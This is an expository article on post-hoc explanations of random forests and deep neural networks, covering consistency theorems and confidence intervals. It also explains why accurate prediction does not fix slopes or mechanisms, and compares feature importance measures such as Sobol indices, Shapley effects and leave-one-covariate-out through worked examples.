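# Post-hoc explanations of random forests and deep neural networks: what statistical theory establishes and why prediction runs ahead of it

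## Random forests, deep networks and explanations made after training

A post-hoc explanation is computed after training to describe a machine-learning model's behaviour without changing the model. Analysts mostly need such explanations for random forests, which average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, and deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums. Both predict well, but nobody can interpret them directly. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which facts lowered their credit score, and a biologist may want to know which of a thousand genes matter to a model's prediction of how a tumour will respond to a drug.

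In principle, an analyst can easily check the predictions of a random forest or deep network by running it on held-out cases and comparing its outputs with what happened. Explanations usually have no such test because, as Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) note in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, analysts rarely observe a true interpretation to compare them with. A table of past loans, for example, has a column for default but none for how much of the predicted risk came from the borrower's income. A good accuracy score does not establish that an explanation is correct either. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels every orange object a basketball will score well on held-out photographs from that collection, and the score alone cannot distinguish it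 from a classifier that responds to the ball's shape and seams.

### The target of prediction

Write X for the features of a case, a list of p numbers such as age, income and blood pressure, and Y for the response. When Y is a number, the usual measure of error is the squared error (Y − f(X))², where f is the model. Squaring penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. The function with the lowest average squared error is the regression function, m(x) = E[Y given X = x], which is the average response among all cases whose features equal x. A short identity shows why. For any model f whose errors have a finite average square,

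E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The first term on the right is noise, the variation in Y that the features do not determine, and no choice of f removes it. The second term measures how far f is from m, averaged over the places where data occur. Regions without data contribute nothing to this average, so a model can reach the lowest possible error and still take any values there.

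In practice m is unknown, so the analyst fits f to a training sample of n cases. Louppe (2014) explains in *Understanding Random Forests* that the error on those same cases understates the error on new ones, because most learning algorithms work by minimising the training error. A flexible model can overfit, reducing its training error to zero by memorising noise, so analysts measure error on a separate test set. Leo Breiman, the statistician who devised random forests, described an early example in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), his essay on the aims of his field. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra. Breiman's team randomly split 30,000 known compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and produced a decision tree with 95% accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

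### How a forest predicts

A regression tree approximates m by dividing the feature space into boxes and predicting one constant in each box. The algorithm starts with all the training cases in a single group, or node. For each feature and each possible cut point, it computes how much splitting the node there would reduce the variance of the responses, and it makes the cut with the largest reduction. It then splits each of the two new nodes in the same way.

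Suppose four cases have feature values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and responses 1, 3, 9 and 11. The responses have mean 6 and variance 17. A cut between the second and third cases gives groups with means 2 and 10 and a variance of 1 within each, a drop of 16. Either of the other two cuts leaves an average within-group variance of about 8.7, a drop of 8.3. The tree therefore cuts in the middle, and if it stops there, it predicts 2 for a new case with feature value 1.5. For a yes-or-no response, the tree uses class impurity instead of variance. Impurity is zero when all the cases in a node belong to one class and largest when the classes are evenly mixed.

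People can read a single tree of moderate size. Breiman once showed Colorado judges a tree from a study of delays in criminal trials, in which one split identified a slow district. Afterwards, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people in that district were dragging their feet. But single trees predict only moderately well, and they are unstable. In Breiman's experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error.

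A random forest makes use of that fragility. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes the algorithm and the default settings of the standard R package, which for regression work as follows.

1. Draw n cases at random, with replacement, from the n training cases. Some cases enter several times and others not at all.
2. Grow a tree on this sample. At each node, pick a few features at random and look for the best cut among those only. The number of candidates, called mtry, is one third of p by default.
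3. Stop dividing a node once it holds fewer than about five cases.
4. Repeat until there are 500 trees, and average their predictions.

For classification the trees vote, and the usual mtry is the square root of p. Choosing the candidates at random lowers the correlation between trees. Without this restriction, one strong feature would supply the top cut in nearly every tree. In a forest with very many trees, the variance of the prediction at a given point equals the variance of one tree multiplied by the correlation between trees. Averaging therefore removes four fifths of the variance if the correlation is 0.2, but almost none if the trees are near copies. The gain in accuracy varies but can be large. On a letter-recognition task, Breiman measured a test error of 12.4% for a single tree and 3.4% for a forest, while on a diabetes data set the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

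Each tree is trained on n cases drawn with replacement from the n training cases, so the chance that a given case is left out is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n. The left-out cases, called the tree's out-of-bag data, serve as a test set for that tree, so researchers can estimate the forest's prediction error without a separate hold-out sample.

A random forest is harder to interpret than a single tree. Its prediction at x is a weighted average of the training responses, with most of the weight on cases that often share a final box with x, and the weights depend on thousands of cuts spread over hundreds of trees.

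### How a deep network predicts

The basic unit of a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation:

h = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ).

A layer consists of many such units side by side, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer gives the prediction. A deep network has many layers, and modern designs add further operations between them. Training means choosing the weights w so that a loss, such as the average squared error, is small on the training sample. The standard method, backpropagation, computes how the loss changes with each weight. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the two steps are repeated many times.

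Two units are enough to show why the weights are hard to interpret. Suppose σ returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. One unit has the weights 1 and −1, so it computes x₁ − x₂ when this is positive, and the other has the weights −1 and 1. The sum of their outputs is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which no single weighted sum could compute. Raising x₁ raises the output when x₁ is larger than x₂ and lowers it when x₁ is smaller, so x₁ has no single effect on the output. Networks in current use can contain billions of weights or more.

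### Scores for a population and scores for one case

Lipton contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, which in its strictest form means that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. Post-hoc methods extract useful information from a trained model without making it transparent. This information may be text, a picture, a set of similar cases or, most often in the statistical literature, a list of numbers.

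A global importance score is a single number that summarises a feature's role over a whole population. The two standard scores for forests are mean decrease impurity (MDI), which adds up the reductions in impurity from cuts on the feature during training, and mean decrease accuracy (MDA), which measures how much the error rises after shuffling the feature's values. Breiman applied a shuffling score to records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features each. The forest misclassified 12.3% of held-out patients, against 17.4% for logistic regression. Features 12 and 17 stood out on the shuffling score, whereas the logistic regression coefficients indicated features 7 and 11. To check the forest result, Breiman ran forests on feature 12 alone and on feature 17 alone, and each had an error of 14.3%. This is good evidence that either feature carries most of the predictive information, but it is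 another test of prediction and doesn't establish how the two features relate to dying of hepatitis.

An attribution, by contrast, explains a single prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. In a linear model, one common attribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value. Income can therefore be important across all applicants but have an attribution of zero for an applicant whose income is exactly average.

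### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Either kind of score may describe the fitted model or the process that generated the data. Anyone with access to the model can query it as often as they like, but the analyst sees the process only through a sample. Breiman warned that when people fit a model to draw conclusions, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

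In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show how much an explanation of a model can differ from an explanation of the data. They trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The records also included body mass index, but the model did not use it. They then computed two versions of the Shapley value, an attribution method from game theory. The version that breaks the statistical links between features gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model, since changing body mass index changes no prediction. The version that keeps those links gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

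Which answer is better depends on the user. A person refused a loan needs an explanation of the bank's model. In a test on real loan records, Chen and colleagues let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking ignored correlations. The biologist uses a model only to learn about the underlying biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep a single gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The ranking that shared credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40. They could make this comparison only because they had specified the true mechanism themselves.

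An explanation can be right about the data and still mislead about causes. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was in the hospital's records, presumably because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A report that asthma lowers the predicted risk is correct about both the model and the data, but a hospital that used it to decide who could wait for treatment would endanger patients.

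### Estimand, consistency, identifiability

One thing that can go wrong here is the choice of estimand, the quantity that a calculation is meant to measure. Someone who averages the incomes in a sample estimates the mean income of the population. If the question was about the typical household, the median may have been the better estimand, and more data will not turn the mean into the median. Importance scores have had this problem from the start. In a published comment on Breiman's essay, the statistician Bradley Efron asked in what sense a feature of the hepatitis data was "important". Breiman conceded in his reply that importance did not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition.

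An estimate is consistent if it converges to its estimand as the sample grows. The standard example is the sample mean, whose variance is σ²/n, where σ is now the standard deviation of a single observation. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the typical error is 1 cm with 100 people and 0.1 cm with 10,000. Biau and Scornet apply the same idea to a whole regression function. They call a model consistent if the average of (mₙ(X) − m(X))² goes to zero as n grows, where mₙ is the model fitted to n cases. This is predictive consistency. The consistency of an explanation needs its own proof, because an explanation is a different calculation with a different target.

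A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Suppose that y = (a + b)x and that perfect data give y = 5x. Then a + b = 5, but a = 2 with b = 3 fits exactly as well as a = 10 with b = −5. Determining a and b requires a further assumption, such as a = b, or a different kind of evidence, not just more of the same data. The same problem arises in a linear model when two features are always equal. If their coefficients are a and b, the predictions depend only on a + b, so the data cannot determine how to divide the credit between the features.

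### Faithfulness and stability

Researchers have no true explanation to compare against, so they rely on properties they can check, such as faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the particular model's output depends on its inputs or parts. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, produced sentences to justify those actions. Such sentences may sound right regardless of what the first model computed.

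An explanation is stable if it hardly changes when the analyst perturbs the data slightly or retrains the model. Gan and colleagues measured stability on a range of benchmark tabular data sets by randomly splitting each one into training and test data 100 times and comparing the lists of top-ranked features. The rankings were notably less stable than the predictions. On one genetic data set, the lists from a random forest's permutation score had an overlap above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other methods stayed below 0.3. Across methods on the same data set, accuracy was mostly unrelated to stability, and only two data sets showed a significant relation. These results cover tabular data and global scores, so they do not carry over directly to explanations of single predictions or to networks trained on images and text.

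Gan and colleagues define reliability as agreement with the truth and treat stability as a prerequisite for it. This is reasonable when the target is the process behind the data, because that process stays the same from one random split to the next. It is less reasonable when the target is the fitted model, because retraining may produce a model that works differently, and faithful explanations of the two models should then differ. Stability also does not imply faithfulness, since a program that always lists the features in alphabetical order is perfectly stable but explains nothing.

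### Breiman's two cultures

The dispute over the value of such explanations goes back to Breiman's 2001 essay. Breiman divided statisticians into a large culture that assumes a model of how nature produced the data and estimates its parameters, and a small one that treats the mechanism as unknown and judges an algorithm by its predictions. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised seeking accuracy first and then trying to understand the model, arguing that more accurate models give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. David Cox, a leading figure of the larger culture, replied that predictions under new conditions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the process. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) rejects Breiman's view that accurate models must be complex, at least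 for noisy tabular data. But Rudin accepts his argument that when many different models fit equally well, one cannot tell from the fit which of them, if any, describes how the data arose.

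## What accurate prediction guarantees and what it leaves open

Breiman advised finding an accurate model first and interpreting it afterwards. Statisticians have since proved that forests and deep networks can converge to the regression function m in average squared error, though usually under conditions narrower than those found in practice. But a model can have a small average squared error even when its slopes are badly wrong.

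### When a forest is consistent

Breiman's algorithm is hard to analyse because each tree uses the responses twice, first to place the cuts and then to compute the average in each final box. For years theorists mostly studied simpler forests whose cuts ignore the responses. Scornet, Biau and Vert (2014), in *Consistency of random forests*, gave the first consistency proof for a forest that keeps Breiman's rule for choosing cuts. They assume that the regression function is additive,

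m(x) = m₁(x₁) + … + mₚ(xₚ),

with each mⱼ continuous, so the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. They also assume that the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, that the noise is Gaussian, and that each tree trains on aₙ cases drawn without replacement, where Breiman drew n with replacement.

Scornet and colleagues' first theorem covers trees that stop splitting early. Let tₙ be the number of final boxes in a tree. If aₙ and tₙ both grow without limit while tₙ(log aₙ)⁹/aₙ goes to zero, the average of (mₙ(X) − m(X))² goes to zero. The proof divides the error into two parts. One part arises because a tree predicts a constant in a box where m varies, and they show that this variation vanishes as the sample grows. The other part is noise in the averages, which vanishes because there are far more cases than boxes. The same argument works for a single tree,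 so this theorem gives no reason to prefer a forest.

The second theorem is closer to practice because the trees are fully grown, with one case per box. Each tree's prediction at x therefore copies the noise in a single response, so a tree is not consistent by itself. The forest can still be consistent if aₙ log n/n goes to zero, because each case then enters a vanishing share of the trees and no single response dominates the prediction at x. The theorem also requires, roughly, that individual responses have little influence on which cases share a box. This condition holds if the cuts ignore the responses or if there is no noise, but Scornet and colleagues say they do not know whether it holds in general.

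Additivity matters because trees choose one cut at a time. Take two yes-or-no features, each an independent fair coin flip, and a response that is 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. A cut on either feature leaves two halves that each have mean ½, so it removes none of the variance. A single cut therefore does not distinguish these features from irrelevant ones, although cutting on both would fit the response perfectly. *On Stopping Rules and Spatial Adaptation for CART* (2026) lists such pure interactions among the settings where CART, the standard tree-growing method, fails. Chi and colleagues excluded them in 2022 with a condition called sufficient impurity decrease, which requires every box to have a cut that removes at least a fixed fraction λ of the variance of m there. Under this condition they proved consistency at a polynomial rate without additivity, as *Consistency of Random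 Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) recounts. The guaranteed rate is slow when λ is small.

### Confidence intervals and bands

A forest that is consistent on average can still be wrong at a particular point, especially near the edges of the feature space. A patient who wants to know the error of their own prediction needs a different theorem. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, proved one for forests of "honest" trees, in which no response serves both to place cuts and to compute predictions. One way to build an honest tree is to divide its subsample in half, place the cuts with one half and average the responses of the other. For such a forest,

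(mₙ(x) − m(x)) / σₙ(x)

approaches a standard normal distribution, and the analyst can estimate the standard deviation σₙ(x) from the trees themselves. The prediction plus or minus 1.96σₙ(x) is then an approximate 95% confidence interval for m(x).

The conditions are demanding. The features must be independent and uniform (a density bounded away from zero and infinity also works), and m must be Lipschitz, so that its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. At every split, each feature must have some minimum chance of being chosen, and each side must keep at least a fixed share of the cases.

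The subsample size s also has to grow at the right rate. Wager and Athey give the example m(x) = x₁ + x₂ at the corner where both features are zero. All neighbouring points have larger responses, so the forest predicts too high. The bias shrinks like 1/√s and the variance like s/n. If s grows more slowly than √n, the squared bias eventually exceeds the variance, and the interval narrows around a value that is too high. Their general theorem takes s proportional to a power of n. Even with the most favourable settings the theorem allows, that power must exceed 0.93 for two features and 0.98 for ten.

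Wager and Athey wanted these results for a quantity that has no test set. A drug's effect on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcome with the drug and without it, and nobody observes both. Explanations similarly have no test set. For drug effects, the guarantee comes from a precise estimand, a proof, and assumptions about how patients came to be treated.

In 2025 two groups obtained more explicit results for centred forests, which cut every box at its midpoint along a feature chosen at random, without using the data. Mayala, Scornet and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests*, treat a yes-or-no response with uniform features and a Lipschitz m. If each final box results from k cuts, the standard deviation of the prediction shrinks like the square root of 2ᵏ/(n·k^((p−1)/2)), and they give the exact constant. Their basic theorem describes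 how far the prediction falls from its expected value. Centring the result on m(x) instead requires deeper trees, so that the bias vanishes fast enough.

Neumeyer, Rabe and Trabs (2025), in *Asymptotic confidence bands for centered purely random forests*, constructed a band that contains m at every point at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their result assumes that the features have a density bounded away from zero over the whole feature space. The random cuts in centred forests produce too many long, thin boxes in which m can vary a lot, so the paper also introduces a variant that limits how much the number of cuts can differ between features. This variant reaches the best possible rate, which for a Lipschitz m is a mean squared error of order n^(−2/(2+p)). With ten features, halving this error takes 64 times as much data.

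There is still no comparable theorem for Breiman's forests, which use bootstrap samples and cuts that depend on the responses. *Empirical Likelihood for Random Forests and Ensembles* (Chiang, Matsushita and Otsu, 2025) improved the intervals for practical numbers of trees, but its theory for forests also requires honest trees.

### Rates and exact fits in deep networks

No method can beat the rate n^(−2/(2+p)) if all one knows about m is that it is Lipschitz. A network can do better if m has a simpler structure. In *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (2020), Johannes Schmidt-Hieber considered regression functions built in stages from components that each take only a few inputs. If every component is Lipschitz and takes at most t inputs, a suitable deep network has an error of order n^(−2/(2+t)), up to logarithmic factors. With t = 2, halving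 the error takes about four times as much data, however many features there are. The theorem applies to sparse networks, with most weights equal to zero, that come close to the lowest training error in their class, but it does not establish that ordinary training finds such a network.

Engineers often train large networks until they fit the training data almost exactly, noise included. Many of these networks still predict well, contrary to the older view of overfitting. *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?* (Arnould, Boyer and Scornet, 2022) reviews the theory of this "benign" overfitting. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves a case of it for networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent to distinguish two well-separated classes in high dimension, with a constant fraction of the training labels wrong. The trained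 network reproduces every wrong label and still has close to the lowest achievable error on new cases. Such a network is much simpler than a modern language model, but the result disproves the general claim that a model which has memorised noise must predict badly.

### Why forests predict well

Theorems about the limit of infinite data do not explain why forests do so well on a few hundred cases. The standard explanation is the drop in variance from averaging weakly correlated trees. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, gives an exact identity for a forest of B trees when the training inputs are fixed:

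variance of the forest = V/B + (1 − 1/B)C,

where V is the variance of one tree's prediction and C is the covariance between two trees. With V = 1 and C = 0.2, 500 trees already bring the variance down to 0.2016, against a limit of 0.2. O'Connell proves that C stays positive even if the trees share no training cases, because separately grown trees tend to discover the same patterns. Once a forest has a few hundred trees, then, the remaining gains have to come from a smaller C. Lowering mtry achieves this but usually makes the individual trees worse.

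Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, argue that this trade helps when the data are noisy. They argue that a small mtry works like the penalty in ridge regression or the lasso, two linear methods that shrink coefficients towards zero. They show that lowering mtry reduces the forest's degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely the fitted values follow the training responses. On real and synthetic data, the advantage over bagging (the same forest with mtry = p) was larger when the signal was weaker. The most persuasive evidence comes from an experiment without trees, in which they added the same kind of randomness to a stepwise procedure for linear regression. In noisy problems with few features, the randomized procedure could beat even the lasso.

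Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that forests work "not in spite, but because of interpolation", where interpolation means fitting every training label. A fully grown tree confines the effect of a mislabelled case to a small box. Other trees draw that box differently, so after the vote the error affects only a tiny neighbourhood. This explains why deep trees do little harm when most labels are right.

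Interpolation is less convincing as a general explanation. Mentch and Zhou note that a bootstrap forest with a fixed number of trees need not fit every label. An exact fit is guaranteed if every training case appears in more than half of the trees. By their approximation, the chance of this is only about 1% with 100 trees and 1,000 training cases. Arnould and colleagues showed that interpolation alone does not ensure consistency either. Centred forests deep enough to interpolate are inconsistent, because the share of new cases that land in empty boxes does not vanish. Forests that cut at the median of the data can interpolate and still be consistent. For Breiman's forests, the evidence that interpolation and consistency can occur together comes from simulations without the bootstrap.

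Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, reconcile the two accounts by treating a forest as a smoother, a method whose predictions are weighted averages of the training responses. Suppose there are two training cases, one at (0, 0) with response 0 and one at (1, 1) with response 10. A cut in the middle of x₁ and a cut in the middle of x₂ separate them equally well, so each tree uses one at random. Every tree fits both training points exactly, so the forest does too. At the new point (0.9, 0.1), trees that cut x₁ predict 10 and trees that cut x₂ predict 0, so a forest with equal numbers of each predicts 5. The forest smooths more at new points than at training points, as Wyner and colleagues described, and the smoothing comes from the randomness that Mentch and Zhou emphasised.

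A tree fully grown on these two cases cannot predict 5 anywhere. Curth and colleagues conclude that a forest can represent functions its trees cannot, so its advantage is more than reduced variance. *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) also reports results against the view that reduced variance is the whole explanation, and describes the field as lacking a complete consensus. According to *When do Random Forests work?* (2025), it is still unclear for which kinds of data the benefit of lower correlation outweighs the added bias. The smoothing account seems to me the most complete of the three, but it was developed to explain accuracy.

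In the example with two cases, accurate prediction does not show which feature matters, because one tree depends only on x₁, the other only on x₂, and both fit perfectly.

### Accurate predictions with the wrong slope

Some summaries of a model are accurate whenever the model is. Suppose the average squared difference between a model's predictions and m is 0.0001, and a group makes up 4% of the population. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the model's average prediction for the group is within √(0.0001/0.04) = 0.05 of the true average. If the model is consistent, its average prediction for the group is too.

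Slopes are different. Suppose that m depends smoothly on one feature and that the model fitted to n cases is

gₙ(x) = m(x) + (1/n) sin(n²x).

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so gₙ is never further than 1/n from m, and the model is consistent. The derivative of gₙ is m′(x) + n cos(n²x), which describes gₙ correctly but is useless as a description of m. At x = 0 it equals m′(0) + n, so with n = 100 the slope is off by 100, even though every prediction is within 0.01 of the truth. More data improves the predictions but increases the error in the slope at zero.

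Forests have a milder version of this problem. A forest's prediction is constant between cuts, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. If m(x) = 2x, a consistent forest has the wrong slope at almost every point, whatever the sample size. The analyst can compare predictions at two points a fixed distance t apart. If both predictions are within ε of the truth, the average slope between the points is off by at most 2ε/t, or 0.04 when ε = 0.01 and t = 0.5.

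To recover the slope at a point, one needs a limit on how fast slopes can change. Suppose that the second derivatives of both the model and m are at most M in size, and let h be the difference between the two functions. By Taylor's theorem, h(x + t) differs from h(x) + t·h′(x) by at most Mt². Since h is never larger than ε,

|h′(x)| ≤ 2ε/t + Mt.

The best choice of t is √(2ε/M), which gives a slope error of at most 2√(2εM), provided that x + t or x − t is in the region. With M = 1, predictions accurate to 0.01 determine the slope to within 0.29, and those accurate to 0.0001 to within 0.029. The bound does not hold for the oscillating model with any fixed M, because the model's second derivative grows like n³.

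The Lipschitz condition in the forest theorems is too weak for this purpose. The function (1/n) sin(nx) never has a slope steeper than 1, and it shrinks to zero as n grows, but its slope at x = 0 is always 1. The forest theorems also restrict only m, while the bound on second derivatives must also hold for the fitted model. Networks built from units that return either their input or zero do not automatically satisfy this bound, because their slopes jump wherever a unit switches on.

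### Features that move together

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case, as when a table records the same length in two ways. The functions

x₁,  x₂  and  100x₁ − 99x₂

give identical predictions on all such data. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). Asked what happens when x₁ alone rises by one unit, the three models give an increase of 1, no change and an increase of 100. Data from the line x₁ = x₂ determine only the sum of the two coefficients, which is 1 for all three.

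Full support helps here, but smoothness does not, because these functions are already linear. Full support means that data occur throughout the region of interest and not just along a line. Two continuous functions with zero average squared distance must then agree everywhere in the region, and so must their gradients where these exist. The uniform features in the forest theorems satisfy this assumption, but measurements such as height and weight, or the brightness of neighbouring pixels, may come close to violating it.

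Even with full support, telling two models apart may take a very large sample. Let x₂ equal x₁ plus a small independent deviation with standard deviation 0.01, and let the response be ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ plus noise with standard deviation 1. Only the deviations provide information about a, so the standard error of its estimate is about 100/√n. Distinguishing a = 1 from a = 0 at two standard errors requires a standard error of 0.5, and therefore 40,000 cases. Yet mistaking one model for the other adds only 0.0001 to a mean squared error of 1, which is too little to detect with an ordinary test set.

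### One function, different mechanisms

Finally, knowing the fitted function exactly at every input determines its gradients but not how the model computes it. Suppose two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are uniform between 0 and 1, and the response is 1 when both exceed ½ and 0 otherwise. One tree cuts on x₁ first and then cuts the upper half on x₂. Another does the reverse. Both trees represent the same function, which treats the features symmetrically. But in the first tree, the cut on x₁ reduces the variance by 1/16 and the cut on x₂ reduces it by 1/8, so a score based on these reductions is twice as high for x₂ as for x₁. In the second tree, the scores are reversed.

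Networks have the same freedom. Some of it is trivial: if the activation [u] returns u when u is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes nothing. Other differences are more substantial. For features between 0 and 1, the familiar two-unit formula for the distance between x₁ and x₂, [x₁ − x₂] + [x₂ − x₁], always equals

2[x₁ − x₂] − [x₁ − x₂ + 1] + 1.

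Each formula is a network with two hidden units. In the first network, the second unit is active only when x₂ is larger than x₁, so removing it makes the output wrong only for those inputs. The other network has no such unit. Its second unit is active for practically every input, so removing it makes the output wrong almost everywhere.

The two networks agree at every possible input, so assuming smoothness or full support cannot determine which of the two computations a network performs. A finite sample rules out even fewer models, since it is also consistent with some whose predictions differ slightly. To distinguish the two computations, an analyst has to look at the network's weights or intervene on its units.

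## Which quantity an importance score is meant to measure

Ranking features by importance requires choosing a definition of importance, even for an analyst who knows the regression function m and the distribution of the data exactly. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, illustrate this with 731 days of bike-rental records. They trained a random forest with default settings, which explained 90% of the variance in test data. They then scored each of its 12 features in two ways, by shuffling the feature's values and by refitting the forest without the feature. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began were in the top six on both lists, but in different orders. More data would not necessarily reconcile the two rankings, because the scores estimate different quantities.

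The right quantity to measure depends on the question. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor who has measured several biomarkers in patients with and without a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, whether one of them still helps predict the disease once all the others are known, or whether a group of other biomarkers could replace it. A biomarker can be strongly associated with the disease and still add nothing to the others, so no single score can be used to answer all three questions.

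### Four scores for one pair of features

Suppose that Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁ is a laboratory measurement. A cheaper test, X₂, has correlation 0.9 with X₁ but does not appear in the formula. The two features are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is independent of both. The regression function is m(x) = x₁.

The best prediction of Y from a set S of features is the average of Y given those features. The variance of this prediction,

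V(S) = Var(E[Y given the features in S]),

is the variance that S explains. Together the two features explain Var(X₁) = 1, and X₁ explains just as much by itself. The best prediction from X₂ is 0.9X₂, which has variance 0.9² = 0.81. The scores below are in units of explained variance. Some authors divide by the whole variance of Y, noise included, which changes every score by the same factor.

The simplest score is the variance that a feature explains alone, V({j}), also called the first-order Sobol index. It is 1 for X₁ and 0.81 for X₂.

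The total Sobol index of feature j is the explained variance lost when the analyst removes j and predicts as well as possible from the remaining features, or V(all features) − V(all except j). Removing X₁ leaves 0.81 of the explained variance, so X₁ scores 0.19. Removing X₂ leaves all of it, so X₂ scores 0.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, define a marginal total Sobol index, in which the feature varies independently of the others. Let X′ be a copy of X in which an independent draw from the same distribution replaces feature j. The index is

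E[Var(m(X′) given the other features)].

A fresh draw of X₁ has variance 1 whatever the value of X₂, so X₁ scores 1. Redrawing X₂ never changes m, so X₂ scores 0.

Shapley effects apply a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. A feature's Shapley effect is the increase in explained variance when it is added to the features before it, averaged over all possible orders. X₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.19 if it comes after X₂, an average of 0.595. X₂ adds 0.81 if it comes first and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.405. For a general correlation ρ, the effects are 1 − ρ²/2 for X₁ and ρ²/2 for X₂ (Cho and Joseph, 2026, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*).

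| Quantity | X₁ | X₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 1 | 0.81 | How well does this feature predict by itself? |
| Total Sobol index | 0.19 | 0 | How much explained variance is lost without it? |
| Marginal total Sobol index | 1 | 0 | How much does m vary when only this feature moves, independently of the others? |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | How much does it add on average, over all orders? |

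In this example, correlation makes the scores on removal smaller than the scores alone, whereas interactions make them larger. For the earlier response that records whether two coin flips agree, the scores are (0, 0) alone and (1, 1) on removal, because neither flip explains anything without the other. The Shapley effects are ½ each. With independent features, a Shapley effect always lies between the score alone and the total index. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that these bounds can fail when features are correlated. In the correlated example above, they fail for X₁, whose Shapley effect is about three times its total index.

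### Removing a feature and refitting

An analyst can estimate the total index by training one model with all the features and another without feature j, then comparing their errors on new cases. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed this procedure under the name leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, where "covariate" is another word for feature. Let m₋ⱼ be the best prediction without feature j. The identity that splits squared error into noise and distance from m gives

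E[(Y − m₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(m(X) − m₋ⱼ(X))²].

This quantity is the total Sobol index before division by a variance, as Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) note in *Feature Importance*. For X₁ it is the average of (X₁ − 0.9X₂)², which is again 0.19. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that another procedure estimates the same quantity under squared error. That procedure keeps the model m, redraws feature j from its distribution given the other features, and halves the resulting rise in error.

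LOCO measures the increase in prediction error without the feature, but users can easily misread a score of zero. If X₁ and X₂ were exact copies, both would score zero even though m depends on X₁. A feature can also score zero under squared error and still be related to Y given the other features. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a feature that affects the spread of Y but not its average.

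### Matching the score to the purpose

Bénard and colleagues distinguish between finding a small set of features that predicts well and listing every influential feature for experts to examine. If two influential features are strongly correlated, the small set needs only one of them, but the list should contain both.

The total index is the natural choice for selecting a small set of features because it measures exactly how much predictive accuracy is lost when a feature is dropped. The analyst should drop one feature at a time and recompute the scores after each removal, because two exact copies of a feature both score zero, and dropping them together could lose everything they predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest scoring groups, starting from one feature and adding those most correlated with it.

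A ranking of all relevant features is harder to define, because "relevant" can mean that a feature carries information about Y or that m depends on it. X₂ is relevant only in the first sense, yet its Shapley effect is 0.405, a result known as "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) notes that such credit can be valuable for setting priorities but is a drawback for detecting spurious variables. Crediting X₂ would tell a clinic that can afford only the cheaper test that this test predicts well, but it would mislead a chemist looking for the substance in the formula.

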